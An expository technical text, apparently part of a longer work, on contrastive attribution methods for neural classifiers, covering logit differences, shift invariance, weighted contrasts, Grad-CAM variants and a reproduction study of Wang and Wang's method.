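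She also criticises researchers for demonstrating their methods only on the correct label. Maps that follow the edges in a picture can be nearly identical for every class, and would look equally sensible if the model were always wrong. This is a strong argument for looking at runner-up classes, since a second map is an easy way to check the first. The tests above confirmed her suspicion for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule.

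But the husky figure is a single example, and some attribution methods do give different maps for different classes. Even a faithful map of the flute logit may highlight the dog's outline if the outline raises the scores of many classes. Mapping the difference between the two scores instead would cancel whatever contributes equally to both. The figure also shows only the pattern of each map, not how much each region contributed, so a region could look the same in both and still have added ten times as much to the husky score.

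Rudin's distinction between where and how still holds despite these replies. Suppose a map for "husky" and a map for "malamute", a similar breed, both highlight the dog's face. The network may have used the colour of the eyes for one breed and the shape of the ears for the other, and a coarse heatmap would show neither. A finer map might separate the eyes from the ears, but it still wouldn't show whether the eyes' colour or their shape mattered. Rudin recommends building models that people can interpret directly, at least where the stakes are high.

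## Explaining one class against another

Philosophers call a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" contrastive, and they call Q the foil. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India to show that what explains an event depends on the foil. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both are causes of the famine, but the drought can explain why it came this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves can explain why it came to India and not to other countries.

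Papers on contrastive attribution tend to cite Lipton's 1990 work or Tim Miller's 2019 survey. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* that Miller found most explanations are contrastive, though people often leave the foil implicit in the context.

Lipton himself thinks a contrastive explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between P and Q. He borrows a case from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford didn't send one. Lewis's wish to be near good friends doesn't explain it, though it was one of his reasons for going, because he had good friends at Oxford too. The shaft in the syringe example doesn't explain the difference either, because it raised the syringe score as much as the screwdriver score.

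### The logit difference

The simplest target for a contrastive question is the logit difference, z_P − z_Q, where P is usually the predicted class and Q is the contrast class. The two probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

p_P / p_Q = exp(z_P) / exp(z_Q) = exp(z_P − z_Q)

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For screwdriver and syringe it is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the classifier assigns screwdriver about 1.65 times the probability of syringe.

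Subtracting the syringe row from the screwdriver row gives attributions of 0 for the shaft, 2 for the grip and −1.5 for the barrel. These attributions also predict how the difference changes when we remove a part. The difference stays at 0.5 without the shaft, falls to −1.5 without the grip and rises to 2 without the barrel.

The barrel's negative number is as much a part of the answer as the grip's positive one. Lewis proposed that a cause explains "P rather than Q" if it caused P and would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass this test without explaining the contrast. An attribution for the difference would list both invitations, with opposite signs, but a heatmap that shows only positive values would leave out the one from Oxford. Likewise, the grip accounts for the prediction only because its 2 units outweigh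 the barrel's 1.5. Lipton leaves open what to say when several differences work against each other, while the logit difference adds them up.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

So far, the case for the logit difference is that it leaves out what the two classes share. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a more basic reason to distrust single logits. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit. The probability of class k becomes

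exp(z_k + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g) exp(z_k) / [exp(g) Σ_j exp(z_j)] = p_k

The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, so it makes the same predictions and has the same training loss. But the gradient of class k's logit has changed from ∇z_k to ∇z_k + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function of the input.

In the syringe example, let g be 4 when the barrel is present and 0 when it is absent. This adds 4 to the barrel's contribution for every class:

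| Class | Shaft | Grip | Barrel | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver (predicted) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.615 |
| Syringe (true label) | 3 | 0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 0.373 |
| Spoon | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.011 |

The barrel now has the largest attribution for "screwdriver", although it is the only part that favours syringe over screwdriver. This classifier gives the same probabilities as the original. The attributions for screwdriver minus syringe are still 0, 2 and −1.5, because the added 4 cancels.

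We can work out which other targets have this immunity. Let the target be a linear combination of logits with fixed weights, h = Σ_k a_k z_k. After the shift it becomes

Σ_k a_k (z_k + g) = h + g × Σ_k a_k

If the weights sum to zero, the last term vanishes and g has no effect on h. Otherwise, a suitable g can change the gradient of h by any amount. A single logit is therefore affected, since its weight is 1, and so is the negated logit that Selvaraju and colleagues use to find evidence against a class, since its weight is −1. A logit difference is unaffected, and every other combination with zero-sum weights is a weighted sum of logit differences, because subtracting one reference class's logit from each logit leaves the total unchanged. Probabilities, and anything computed from them alone, are also unaffected.

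Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used such a shift to mislead Grad-CAM. In a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet, they added 10 times the sum of the activations in the upper-left position of the last pooling layer to every logit. On a photograph with a soccer ball, Grad-CAM for the ball's logit highlighted the ball in the original network. In the altered network, it highlighted the upper-left corner, both for the ball and for "maze". With probabilities as targets, the two networks had the same maps. Maps for logit differences should also be unchanged, because the added term cancels.

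The demonstration uses only a few pictures, but the algebra guarantees that the altered network's outputs match the original's on every picture. Lerma and Lucas point out that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice. Further training wouldn't undo it, because the training loss doesn't depend on the added term. For the same reason, they think something similar could arise by accident. They distinguish their example from a network that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark correctly reveals a fault in that network, whereas a map that highlights the corner shows nothing about how the altered network reaches its probabilities.

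Srinivas and Fleuret go a little too far when they conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". A trained network has one particular set of logits, and a map of the screwdriver logit can describe that logit correctly. But part of the map may concern something that has no effect on the probabilities, and the map doesn't show which part.

### Why logit gradients usually look sensible

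Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet in ordinary networks they often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier's logits also contain a rough model of what images look like. Suppose exp(z_k) is proportional to the joint probability density of the image and class k. The probability of class k given the image is then exp(z_k) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, which is the softmax. We can therefore read any softmax classifier as a model of images, although nobody trained it to be one. The gradient of z_k then points towards images more typical of class k. If the implicit model is roughly right, the gradient will pick out features typical of the class, as people expect a good explanation to do.

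This reading also gives a meaning to the part of a logit that a shift can change. Each logit is the sum of two terms:

z_k = log p_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second term is the same for every class and, under the density interpretation, measures how typical the image is overall. An attribution for a single logit mixes the two terms, but subtracting one logit from another removes the second term.

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty, called score matching, that pushes the implicit image model towards the real images, and another had a penalty that pushes it away from them. They first generated images that maximise a class's logit, to check that the penalties worked. A separately trained classifier assigned 72.75 per cent of the score-matched network's images to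 the intended class, compared with 59.47 per cent for the ordinary network and 16.40 per cent for the network with the opposite penalty.

They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The score-matched network kept more than the ordinary one, and the network with the opposite penalty kept the least, as the hypothesis predicts. More surprisingly, the score-matched network's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. This suggests that logit gradients largely reflect what the images are like, more than how a particular network decides.

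A third version of the network, which only had a penalty on the size of its gradients, did as well as the score-matched one without any training to model images. Srinivas and Fleuret don't know why, nor do they know why ordinary training should produce a reasonable image model. Score matching reduced accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent. They advise avoiding explanations based on logit gradients where possible, and running deletion tests on probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

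Even with zero-sum weights, two networks with nearly identical probabilities can have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the slope by m times as much, and m can be arbitrarily large. The same ripple can be added to a logit difference.

### Subtracting two finished maps

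Subtracting one class's attribution map from another's gives the same result as explaining the difference between their scores directly if the method is linear in the target, as plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are.

Grad-CAM is linear until its last step. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, write its map for class c as

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A_k)

where A_k is the k-th feature map and α_k^c is the gradient of z_c with respect to that map, averaged over its cells. Differentiation is linear, so the weights for z_P − z_Q are α_k^P − α_k^Q, and up to this point subtraction is harmless. But suppose that in one cell the weighted sums are −1 for P and −3 for Q. The difference is 2, so that cell favours P over Q. If we apply the ReLU to each map first, both values become 0, and so does their difference. In a cell with 3 for P and −2 for Q, the correct value is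 5 and the subtracted maps give 3. Subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps therefore loses evidence against Q. Wang and colleagues leave out this ReLU when they compute feature maps for their contrastive explanations.

Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 before subtracting causes a similar error. The screwdriver attributions become 1, 0.67 and 0, and the spoon attributions become 1, 0 and 0, so the difference for the shaft is 0 instead of the correct value, 2.

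Zhang and colleagues' method avoids both errors by changing the target before it computes the map. They developed it for classes that differ only in details, such as the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two birds with blue bodies. When Grad-CAM uses the last layer before a linear classifier, the weights α_k^c are proportional to the classifier's weights for that class, so classes with similar weights have similar maps. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the maps for the two species were almost identical and covered the body. When the target was the difference, the map moved to the wings, whose colour tells the birds apart.

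To measure the improvement, they masked the most highlighted 5 per cent of pixels and recorded how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. With Grad-CAM, the new target raised this difference from 0.174 to 0.192 on a set of 525 bird species and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. These gains are small, and some gain would be expected because the test measures the same contrast that the method targets.

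By default, the method uses z_P − 0.6 z_Q rather than the plain logit difference, and combines the results for the three most similar classes. Zhang and colleagues present the 0.6 as a useful weight to adjust, since at 0 the map shows the whole object and higher values bring out finer details. But the weights on the two logits sum to 0.4, so a shift that adds the same amount to every logit can still change the map. For screwdriver and syringe, this target gives attributions of 1.2 to the shaft, 2 to the grip and −0.9 to the barrel. In the shifted classifier, the barrel's attribution becomes 0.7, so it counts as evidence for screwdriver instead of syringe. Raising the 0.6 to 1 prevents this because the weights then sum to zero.

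### Contrastive relevance propagation

Subtraction has also been used to repair a method whose maps hardly change with the target class. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied relevance propagation, mostly with the z⁺ rule, to three image networks. For each image, they made maps for the top three classes and for a random set of ten others, and found the maps almost identical. To fix this, they subtracted a second map representing "not this class" and set negative values to zero. They made the second map by propagating relevance either from all the other classes, with the original class's score shared equally among them, or from the same class, with the signs of the weights into its output reversed.

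Relevance propagation preserves the total, so both maps sum to the same score and can be subtracted without rescaling. A later analysis by Sixt and colleagues may explain why subtraction helps. If the z⁺ rule produces nearly the same pattern for every target, subtraction removes that pattern and leaves the little class information that survived the backward pass. That information was enough to separate a zebra from an elephant in photographs that contained both. However, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes, which people are most likely to want to compare, still had similar maps.

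Their numerical results were mixed. They covered a small patch at the highest point of each map and measured how far the true class's activation fell, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. On VGG-16 the fall was 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for guided backpropagation. On AlexNet, an older network, the contrastive versions produced the largest falls. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map whichever class is chosen, so a test on which it can score highest doesn't measure contrast. Covering a patch that supports zebra and elephant equally would lower the zebra activation just as much as covering one that supports only zebra.

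Equal totals also differ from zero-sum weights. In the syringe example, the first version subtracts a syringe map and a spoon map, each scaled to a total of 2.5, half the screwdriver logit. The result is −1.17 for the shaft, 2 for the grip and −0.83 for the barrel, so only the grip remains when the negative values are removed. In the shifted classifier, the same procedure gives 0.51, 2 and −2.51, and the shaft appears as a reason for "screwdriver". The result changes because the scaling depends on the logits, which the shift alters. Spoon also counts as much as syringe, although the classifier gives it a probability of only 0.011.

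### Contrasts between internal features

Pixels are often too small a unit for describing how two similar classes differ. Leino and colleagues therefore attributed the contrast to feature maps in a middle layer of VGG-16, then showed which part of the photograph each one responded to. When they explained the network's tendency to predict "sports car" over "convertible", the most influential feature map responded to the top of the car in most of their pictures. For one photograph, they also explained the sports-car output alone, and the two most influential units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has.

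The result is plausible because the roof is the obvious difference between the two kinds of car. But the evidence is a handful of photographs, and the paper's deletion curves cover only the predicted class. Leino and colleagues also subtract probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves their target unchanged, but its gradient gives some weight to every other class.

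Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with the last hidden layer of text classifiers. Write h for the vector of activations in that layer and w_k for the classifier's weights for class k, so that z_k = w_k · h. The logit difference is then

z_P − z_Q = (w_P − w_Q) · h = u · h

The vector h may have hundreds of dimensions, but only its component along the direction u affects the choice between P and Q. The part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi and colleagues therefore project h onto u, which discards that part.

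To find out which words matter, they mask a word and measure the change in p_P / (p_P + p_Q), the probability of P given that the class is either P or Q. For screwdriver against syringe, this ratio is 0.622. The ratio depends only on z_P − z_Q, which the projection leaves unchanged, so projecting doesn't affect this measure. It can be calculated directly from the two logits.

Jacovi and colleagues applied the measure to a language model trained to judge whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models are known to rely on word overlap, and tend to answer "entailment" if all the content words of the second sentence appear in the first. The researchers removed the information about overlap from the hidden layer in cases where the model had predicted entailment. The two-class probability of entailment fell by 0.433 against neutral, but by only 0.006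 against contradiction, so the model used overlap almost entirely to rule out "neutral". An explanation of the entailment score alone could have shown that overlap mattered, but not which alternative it ruled out. The numbers depend on the removal method, which deletes only information that a linear classifier could read.

The newest of these methods is again applied to images. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, for a class from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, then uses Integrated Gradients to divide the logit difference among them. The main example is distinguishing a beagle from an English foxhound. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for this distinction, and another counted strongly in favour of the foxhound.

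They also split each concept's score into its effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. Several important concepts raised both the beagle and the foxhound logits, so their effects largely cancelled in the difference. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. This may help explain why the network finds beagles and foxhounds harder to tell apart. However, the objection about shifts applies to the split, though not to the total. Adding g to every logit changes the two effects by amounts that cancel in the total, so a concept could look like shared evidence in one network and one-sided evidence in another that gives identical probabilities.

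Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts. This changed the logit difference in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over a single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the foil, which a single-class ranking isn't designed to find. Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, because ten concepts reproduce the hidden layer only approximately. The concepts also come from images of the target class, so a feature found only in the foil may have no concept to represent it. For example, concepts taken from images of screwdrivers might not include the barrel.

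Wang and colleagues instead search for a small change to the image that lowers the logit of P and raises that of Q while keeping the other logits nearly constant. They then compare the network's feature maps before and after the change. In a photograph of a hummingbird, separate Grad-CAM maps for "hummingbird" and "nightingale" overlapped, while their method produced one map for each side of the contrast. People in their user study reported more confidence when shown these maps than when shown standard ones, though confidence doesn't show that they understood the network better.

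### Choosing the contrast class

All of these methods need someone to choose Q, and the choice can change the answer completely. The syringe example has three possible pairs:

| Contrast | Shaft | Grip | Barrel | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver minus syringe | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Screwdriver minus spoon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Syringe minus spoon | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The prediction of "screwdriver" looks well founded when compared with spoon, because two parts support it and nothing counts against it. When compared with syringe, it looks like a close decision in which the barrel supported syringe, the correct class. Both rows are accurate, so a developer who wanted to defend the classifier could publish the spoon contrast, and a critic could publish the syringe one.

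*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) illustrates the same effect with a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. Someone explaining why the bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo would point to its neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape, but would point to the whole bird to explain why it is a spoonbill rather than a fox. The example is made up, not produced by a network, but it shows why a distant foil is usually a poor choice. Almost everything about a spoonbill distinguishes it from a fox, so the explanation is nearly as broad as one with no foil.

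The runner-up is a sensible default because it came closest to winning. But a developer investigating a mistake will want to use the true label, if it is known, whether or not it came second. Zhang and colleagues compare a class with the classes most similar to it, and Williamson and colleagues compare it with those the network often confuses it with. Both approaches find typical rivals, which may have had little chance of winning on the particular image. A user surprised by a prediction will want to compare it with the class they expected, which they have to supply to the software.

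Jacovi and colleagues also fix one feature of the input and rank the possible foils by how much that feature helped the predicted class against each. In the syringe example, the grip helps the predicted class by 2 units against either alternative, while the shaft helps it by 2 against spoon and not at all against syringe. This ranking is useful when a heatmap has highlighted a feature and the user wants to know which classes it was evidence against.

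Whoever chooses the foil, the class being compared against, should state it, because readers may otherwise each assume a different one. Jacovi and colleagues warn that people tend to read any explanation as contrastive, and that the foil they have in mind may not be the one the explanation used. In a biography of a dentist, for example, a mention of a medical centre is good evidence for "dentist" over "accountant" but much weaker evidence for "dentist" over "surgeon".

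A few contrasts can together cover everything that affects the probabilities. In the table, subtracting the first row from the second gives the third, so two of the rows are enough. With a thousand classes, 999 differences from one reference class would be enough. A single difference leaves something out. For example, the contrast between screwdriver and syringe gives the shaft a zero, although the shaft is the main reason both classes scored so far above spoon.

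## Logit, log-probability or probability

A logit difference compares a class with one other class, which someone has to choose. A probability doesn't require that choice, because it depends on every logit. But it hardly changes when the network is very confident, so its gradient can be tiny. People sometimes use the logarithm of the probability instead, or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the total probability of all the other classes. At any input, the gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds point in the same direction and differ only in length. The gradient of the class's logit usually points in a different direction.

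### The four gradients

Let t be the class to explain. The gradient of its logit is simply ∇z_t. For the log-probability, take the logarithm of the softmax:

log p_t = z_t − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_j is p_j, so the chain rule gives

∇ log p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j = (1 − p_t) ∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} p_s ∇z_s

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the probability's gradient is p_t times this:

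∇p_t = p_t ∇ log p_t

For the log-odds, the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

log [p_t / (1 − p_t)] = z_t − log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

Write w_t for the gradient of the log-odds. Differentiating gives

w_t = ∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇z_s, where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k) = p_s / (1 − p_t)

The weight α_s is class s's share of the probability that t did not get, and these shares add up to 1. Replacing p_s with (1 − p_t) α_s in the earlier formulas gives

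∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) w_t

∇p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) w_t

In the syringe example, syringe has 97 per cent of the probability that screwdriver did not get, and spoon has 3 per cent. The shaft's contribution to the log-odds is therefore 3 − 0.97 × 3 − 0.03 × 1, or about 0.06. Every part that is present has the value 1, so gradient times input gives these attributions for screwdriver:

| Target | Shaft | Grip | Barrel |
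|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.06 | 2 | −1.46 |
| Log-probability | 0.02 | 0.77 | −0.56 |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.47 | −0.34 |

The last three rows would produce the same heatmap after rescaling. Because spoon has so little probability, they are close to the logit difference between screwdriver and syringe, which gave 0, 2 and −1.5. In each row, the weights on the logits sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all three unchanged.

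For the runner-up, syringe, the log-odds attributions are 0.04 for the shaft, −1.96 for the grip and 1.5 for the barrel. These are nearly the screwdriver values with the signs reversed, as we expect when two classes share almost all the probability.

### The weighted contrast

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, reached the same vector from the contrastive question. They wanted to explain why a network chose one class "but not others", and looked for a good way to subtract the others. Their weighted contrast starts from any attribution φ and subtracts the other classes' attributions in proportion to their probabilities:

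φ^t(weighted) = φ^t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ^s

If φ is the gradient, this is w_t, the gradient of the log-odds. Wang and Wang prove that it is proportional to the explanation of the probability, so one backward pass from the probability can replace a separate pass for every class. The proof also covers gradient times input, Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, and linear approximation, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient rather than by the average gradient.

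Two simpler contrasts also subtract the other classes. The mean contrast subtracts their plain average, which gives 1, 2 and −0.75 in the syringe example. The max contrast subtracts only the highest-scoring other class, so for the predicted class it equals the logit difference with the runner-up.

Wang and Wang compared the mean, max and weighted contrasts on a network that distinguishes 200 species of bird. The mean contrast hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps, because averaging over the 199 other species left very little to subtract. With the max contrast, the maps for the top two species were exact negatives of each other and contained no information about the third. In one photograph, the bird's head raised the scores of both the first-placed groove-billed ani and the third-placed shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast showed that the head counted more for the cowbird.

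### Why Integrated Gradients can rank parts differently

The three contrastive targets have proportional gradients at the input, but Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at points on the path from the baseline to the input. The factors 1 − p_t and p_t(1 − p_t) change with p_t along this path, so the choice of target determines how much weight each point gets.

In the syringe example, all three classes start with a probability of one third at the baseline. Spoon is a serious rival there, and the shaft is what separates screwdriver from spoon. Spoon has lost nearly all its probability by the end of the path. Integrated Gradients includes the early part, so it gives the shaft more credit than the gradient at the input does:

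| Target | Shaft | Grip | Barrel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.38 | 2 | −1.22 | 1.16 |
| Log-probability | 0.21 | 0.99 | −0.58 | 0.61 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 0.28 |

These rows are no longer exactly proportional, which can change a ranking. Suppose we treat a collar on the screwdriver's grip as a separate part that accounts for 0.4 of the grip's 2 units. At the input, the collar ranks well above the shaft for all three targets. With Integrated Gradients, the collar gets 0.40 and the shaft 0.38 for the log-odds target, but the collar gets 0.198 and the shaft 0.209 for the log-probability target. The order reverses because the factor 1 − p_t falls from 0.67 at the baseline to 0.38 at the input, so the log-probability puts more weight on the early part of the path, where the shaft matters more.

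Wang and Wang include Integrated Gradients among the methods for which their equivalence holds, but their argument for including it holds only for logits. They rely on the fact that, in a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the logits. The logits' gradients are then constant along a straight path from a zero baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives the same result as gradient times input. Doubling the input does not double a probability, however. The toy classifier has no bias terms, yet its Integrated Gradients for the probability differ from the gradient-times-input values in the first table.

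### Nudging pixels

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast in two ways. In the first, they raised or lowered every pixel by a tiny amount according to the sign of its attribution, then measured the change in the target class's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. They compared the plain logit gradient with its mean, max and weighted contrasts. The experiment used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and nine pretrained networks, and changed the pixels in one, two or ten steps.

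The weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy the most. Probability and accuracy changed together, but the logit did not change with either. This test uses only the sign of each attribution, so it can't distinguish between attributions for the log-odds, the log-probability and the probability.

The result follows partly from calculus. If each pixel may move by only a small fixed amount, the fastest way to raise a quantity is to move every pixel in the direction of that quantity's gradient. The probability's gradient should therefore raise the probability most, and the logit's gradient should raise the logit most. Consistent with this, when Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment, the weighted and max contrasts raised probability and accuracy, while the plain gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit.

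Eriksson and colleagues also had to correct Wang and Wang's published method. The printed formula uses the attribution for the original image at every step, when it should use the attribution for the current, altered image. It also limits pixel values to a range too wide to have any effect. Wang and Wang reported a maximum change of 0.001 per pixel, but told Eriksson and colleagues that they had used 0.003.

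### Keeping only the highlighted regions

The second experiment is closer to how people use heatmaps. Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections of similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. For each image, they made Grad-CAM maps, without the final ReLU, for the predicted class and the runner-up. They kept the regions where a map was positive, blurred the rest of the image, and ran the network again. They then did the same with the negative regions.

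They measured the relative probability of the top two classes, the two-class ratio that Jacovi and colleagues used. They included only images where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. The table shows the runner-up's average relative probability, with the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues in the last row.

| Images | Unaltered | Positive regions, logit map | Positive regions, weighted map | Negative regions, logit map | Negative regions, weighted map |
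|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Birds (reproduction) | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

If a map separates the evidence for the runner-up from the evidence against it, keeping the positive regions should raise this number and keeping the negative regions should lower it. This held for the weighted maps on every dataset. With the logit maps, keeping the negative regions also raised the number, and in the original bird experiment it did so slightly more than keeping the positive regions.

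Blurring itself may be responsible for some of this. An image too blurred to contain evidence for either class would probably have a relative probability near one half. Losing evidence could therefore be enough to explain a rise from 0.29 to about 0.4, but not a rise to 0.776. Wang and Wang got similar results when they filled the hidden regions with zeros or the average colour instead of blurring them.

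For example, the network gave one of Wang and Wang's photographs a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". When they blurred the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as evidence against the albatross, the albatross probability fell below 0.05, but it rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted map instead.

### What the reproduction criticised

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the birds only, blurring equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of map so that neither could gain by keeping more of the image. The results were much the same. With XGradCAM instead of Grad-CAM, the positive regions raised the runner-up from 0.288 to 0.504 with the logit target and to 0.785 with the weighted one.

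Eriksson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. Wang and Wang report that the ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in the reproduction the negative areas were much larger. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups drew the maps differently, but they couldn't check because the original paper doesn't describe the procedure. That paper also had no link to working code and didn't mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. Its opening figure, which shows the fulmar and the albatross, mislabels the bird.

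A more serious criticism is that all of Wang and Wang's results rely on class probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues think a method that explains the probability will obviously do better on such a measure than one that explains the logit. The measure and the method are especially closely matched for the relative probability, which depends only on the logit difference between the top two classes. The weighted contrast is nearly equal to that difference when two classes dominate, as they often do in the selected images.

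Eriksson and colleagues also consider Wang and Wang's method less new than it appears, since researchers had often run the backward pass from the probability before, and the Grad-CAM paper mentions the option. In their view, Wang and Wang's contribution is to show that this amounts to a weighted contrast between classes. They do accept that Wang and Wang had good reason not to compare their method with other contrastive methods, many of which look for changes to an image that would change its class, or work only on very simple images.

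The method extended to other kinds of attribution with mixed success. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on photographs of food, contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced maps with no visible relation to the image. A method that traces attention through the layers worked better. In a photograph that the network rated as similar to both pad thai and rice, this method highlighted the noodles for the pad thai class and the rice for the rice class. Explaining the probability made the maps more detailed. FullGrad, which also uses the gradients of a network's bias terms, gave maps that were negative everywhere until Eriksson and colleagues rescaled them.

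Lastly, they tested the images Wang and Wang had left out, where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1. The predicted class averaged a relative probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map, so the choice of target made almost no difference. Keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, a smaller gap than on the closer cases.

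Their explanation is that when one class dominates, the remaining probability tends to be spread over many classes, whose attributions largely cancel when averaged, leaving little to subtract from the predicted class's map. Classes with lower logits also tended to have smaller attributions, which makes the subtracted part even smaller.

### Saturation

The usual argument for logits is that the softmax saturates, or levels off, when the network is confident. The gradients of the probability and the log-probability both contain the factor 1 − p, which is 0.000039 for the fireboat photograph. They are therefore about 26,000 times shorter than the gradient of the log-odds. The logit's gradient does not contain this factor.

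In *GAUGE*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the logit rather than the log-probability to score pieces of a classifier's input. The classifier handles inputs with missing parts, such as a heart scan without the patient's table of measurements. Another model fills in what is missing, and GAUGE then reduces the attention that the classifier pays to unhelpful pieces. To score a piece, GAUGE multiplies the gradient of the predicted class's logit by the change that would replace the piece with zeros, then adds up the absolute values. The gradient of the log-probability contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. That difference almost disappears when the model is confident, so Shi and colleagues expect the log-probability to give informative pieces scores that are too low.

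But a small factor matters only if something depends on the absolute size of the scores. The factor 1 − p is the same for every part of an image, so it shrinks all the attributions by the same proportion and disappears when software rescales the heatmap. It also largely disappears in GAUGE for inputs with more than three pieces, because GAUGE standardises those scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The argument is stronger for inputs with two or three pieces, where GAUGE uses the raw scores. Shi and colleagues argue from the formula. Their ablations vary the scoring method, the standardisation and the piece size, but don't replace the logit with the log-probability.

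Saturation does cause trouble when someone compares or averages attributions over many images, because confident predictions contribute almost nothing. It can also cause rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so 1 − p is computed as zero. With Integrated Gradients, the factor changes the pattern of the attributions as well as their size, because it gives little weight to the part of the path where the network is already confident.

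The log-odds avoids the vanishing factor and keeps the contrast with other classes. Computing it directly from the logits, as z_t minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' logits, also avoids the rounding problem. The log-odds does not help if the logits themselves level off.

For a class with a very low probability, the log-probability works nearly as well. In the altered photograph that VGG-16 labelled "airliner", the probability of "tiger cat" was about 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient of that probability is about 10⁻¹⁶ times the weighted contrast, but the gradient of its logarithm is almost equal to the weighted contrast, because 1 − p is nearly 1.

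### Reasons for using probabilities

The probabilities determine both the prediction and the training loss, so it makes sense to use them to explain why the network chose one class over the rest. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps locate the object better and probability maps show the contrast between classes better, and they recommend choosing case by case.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studies how far a tiny change to an image can alter its attribution, which depends on the second derivatives of the function being explained. In a ReLU network, each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The log-probability includes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is curved, so its second derivatives are generally not zero.

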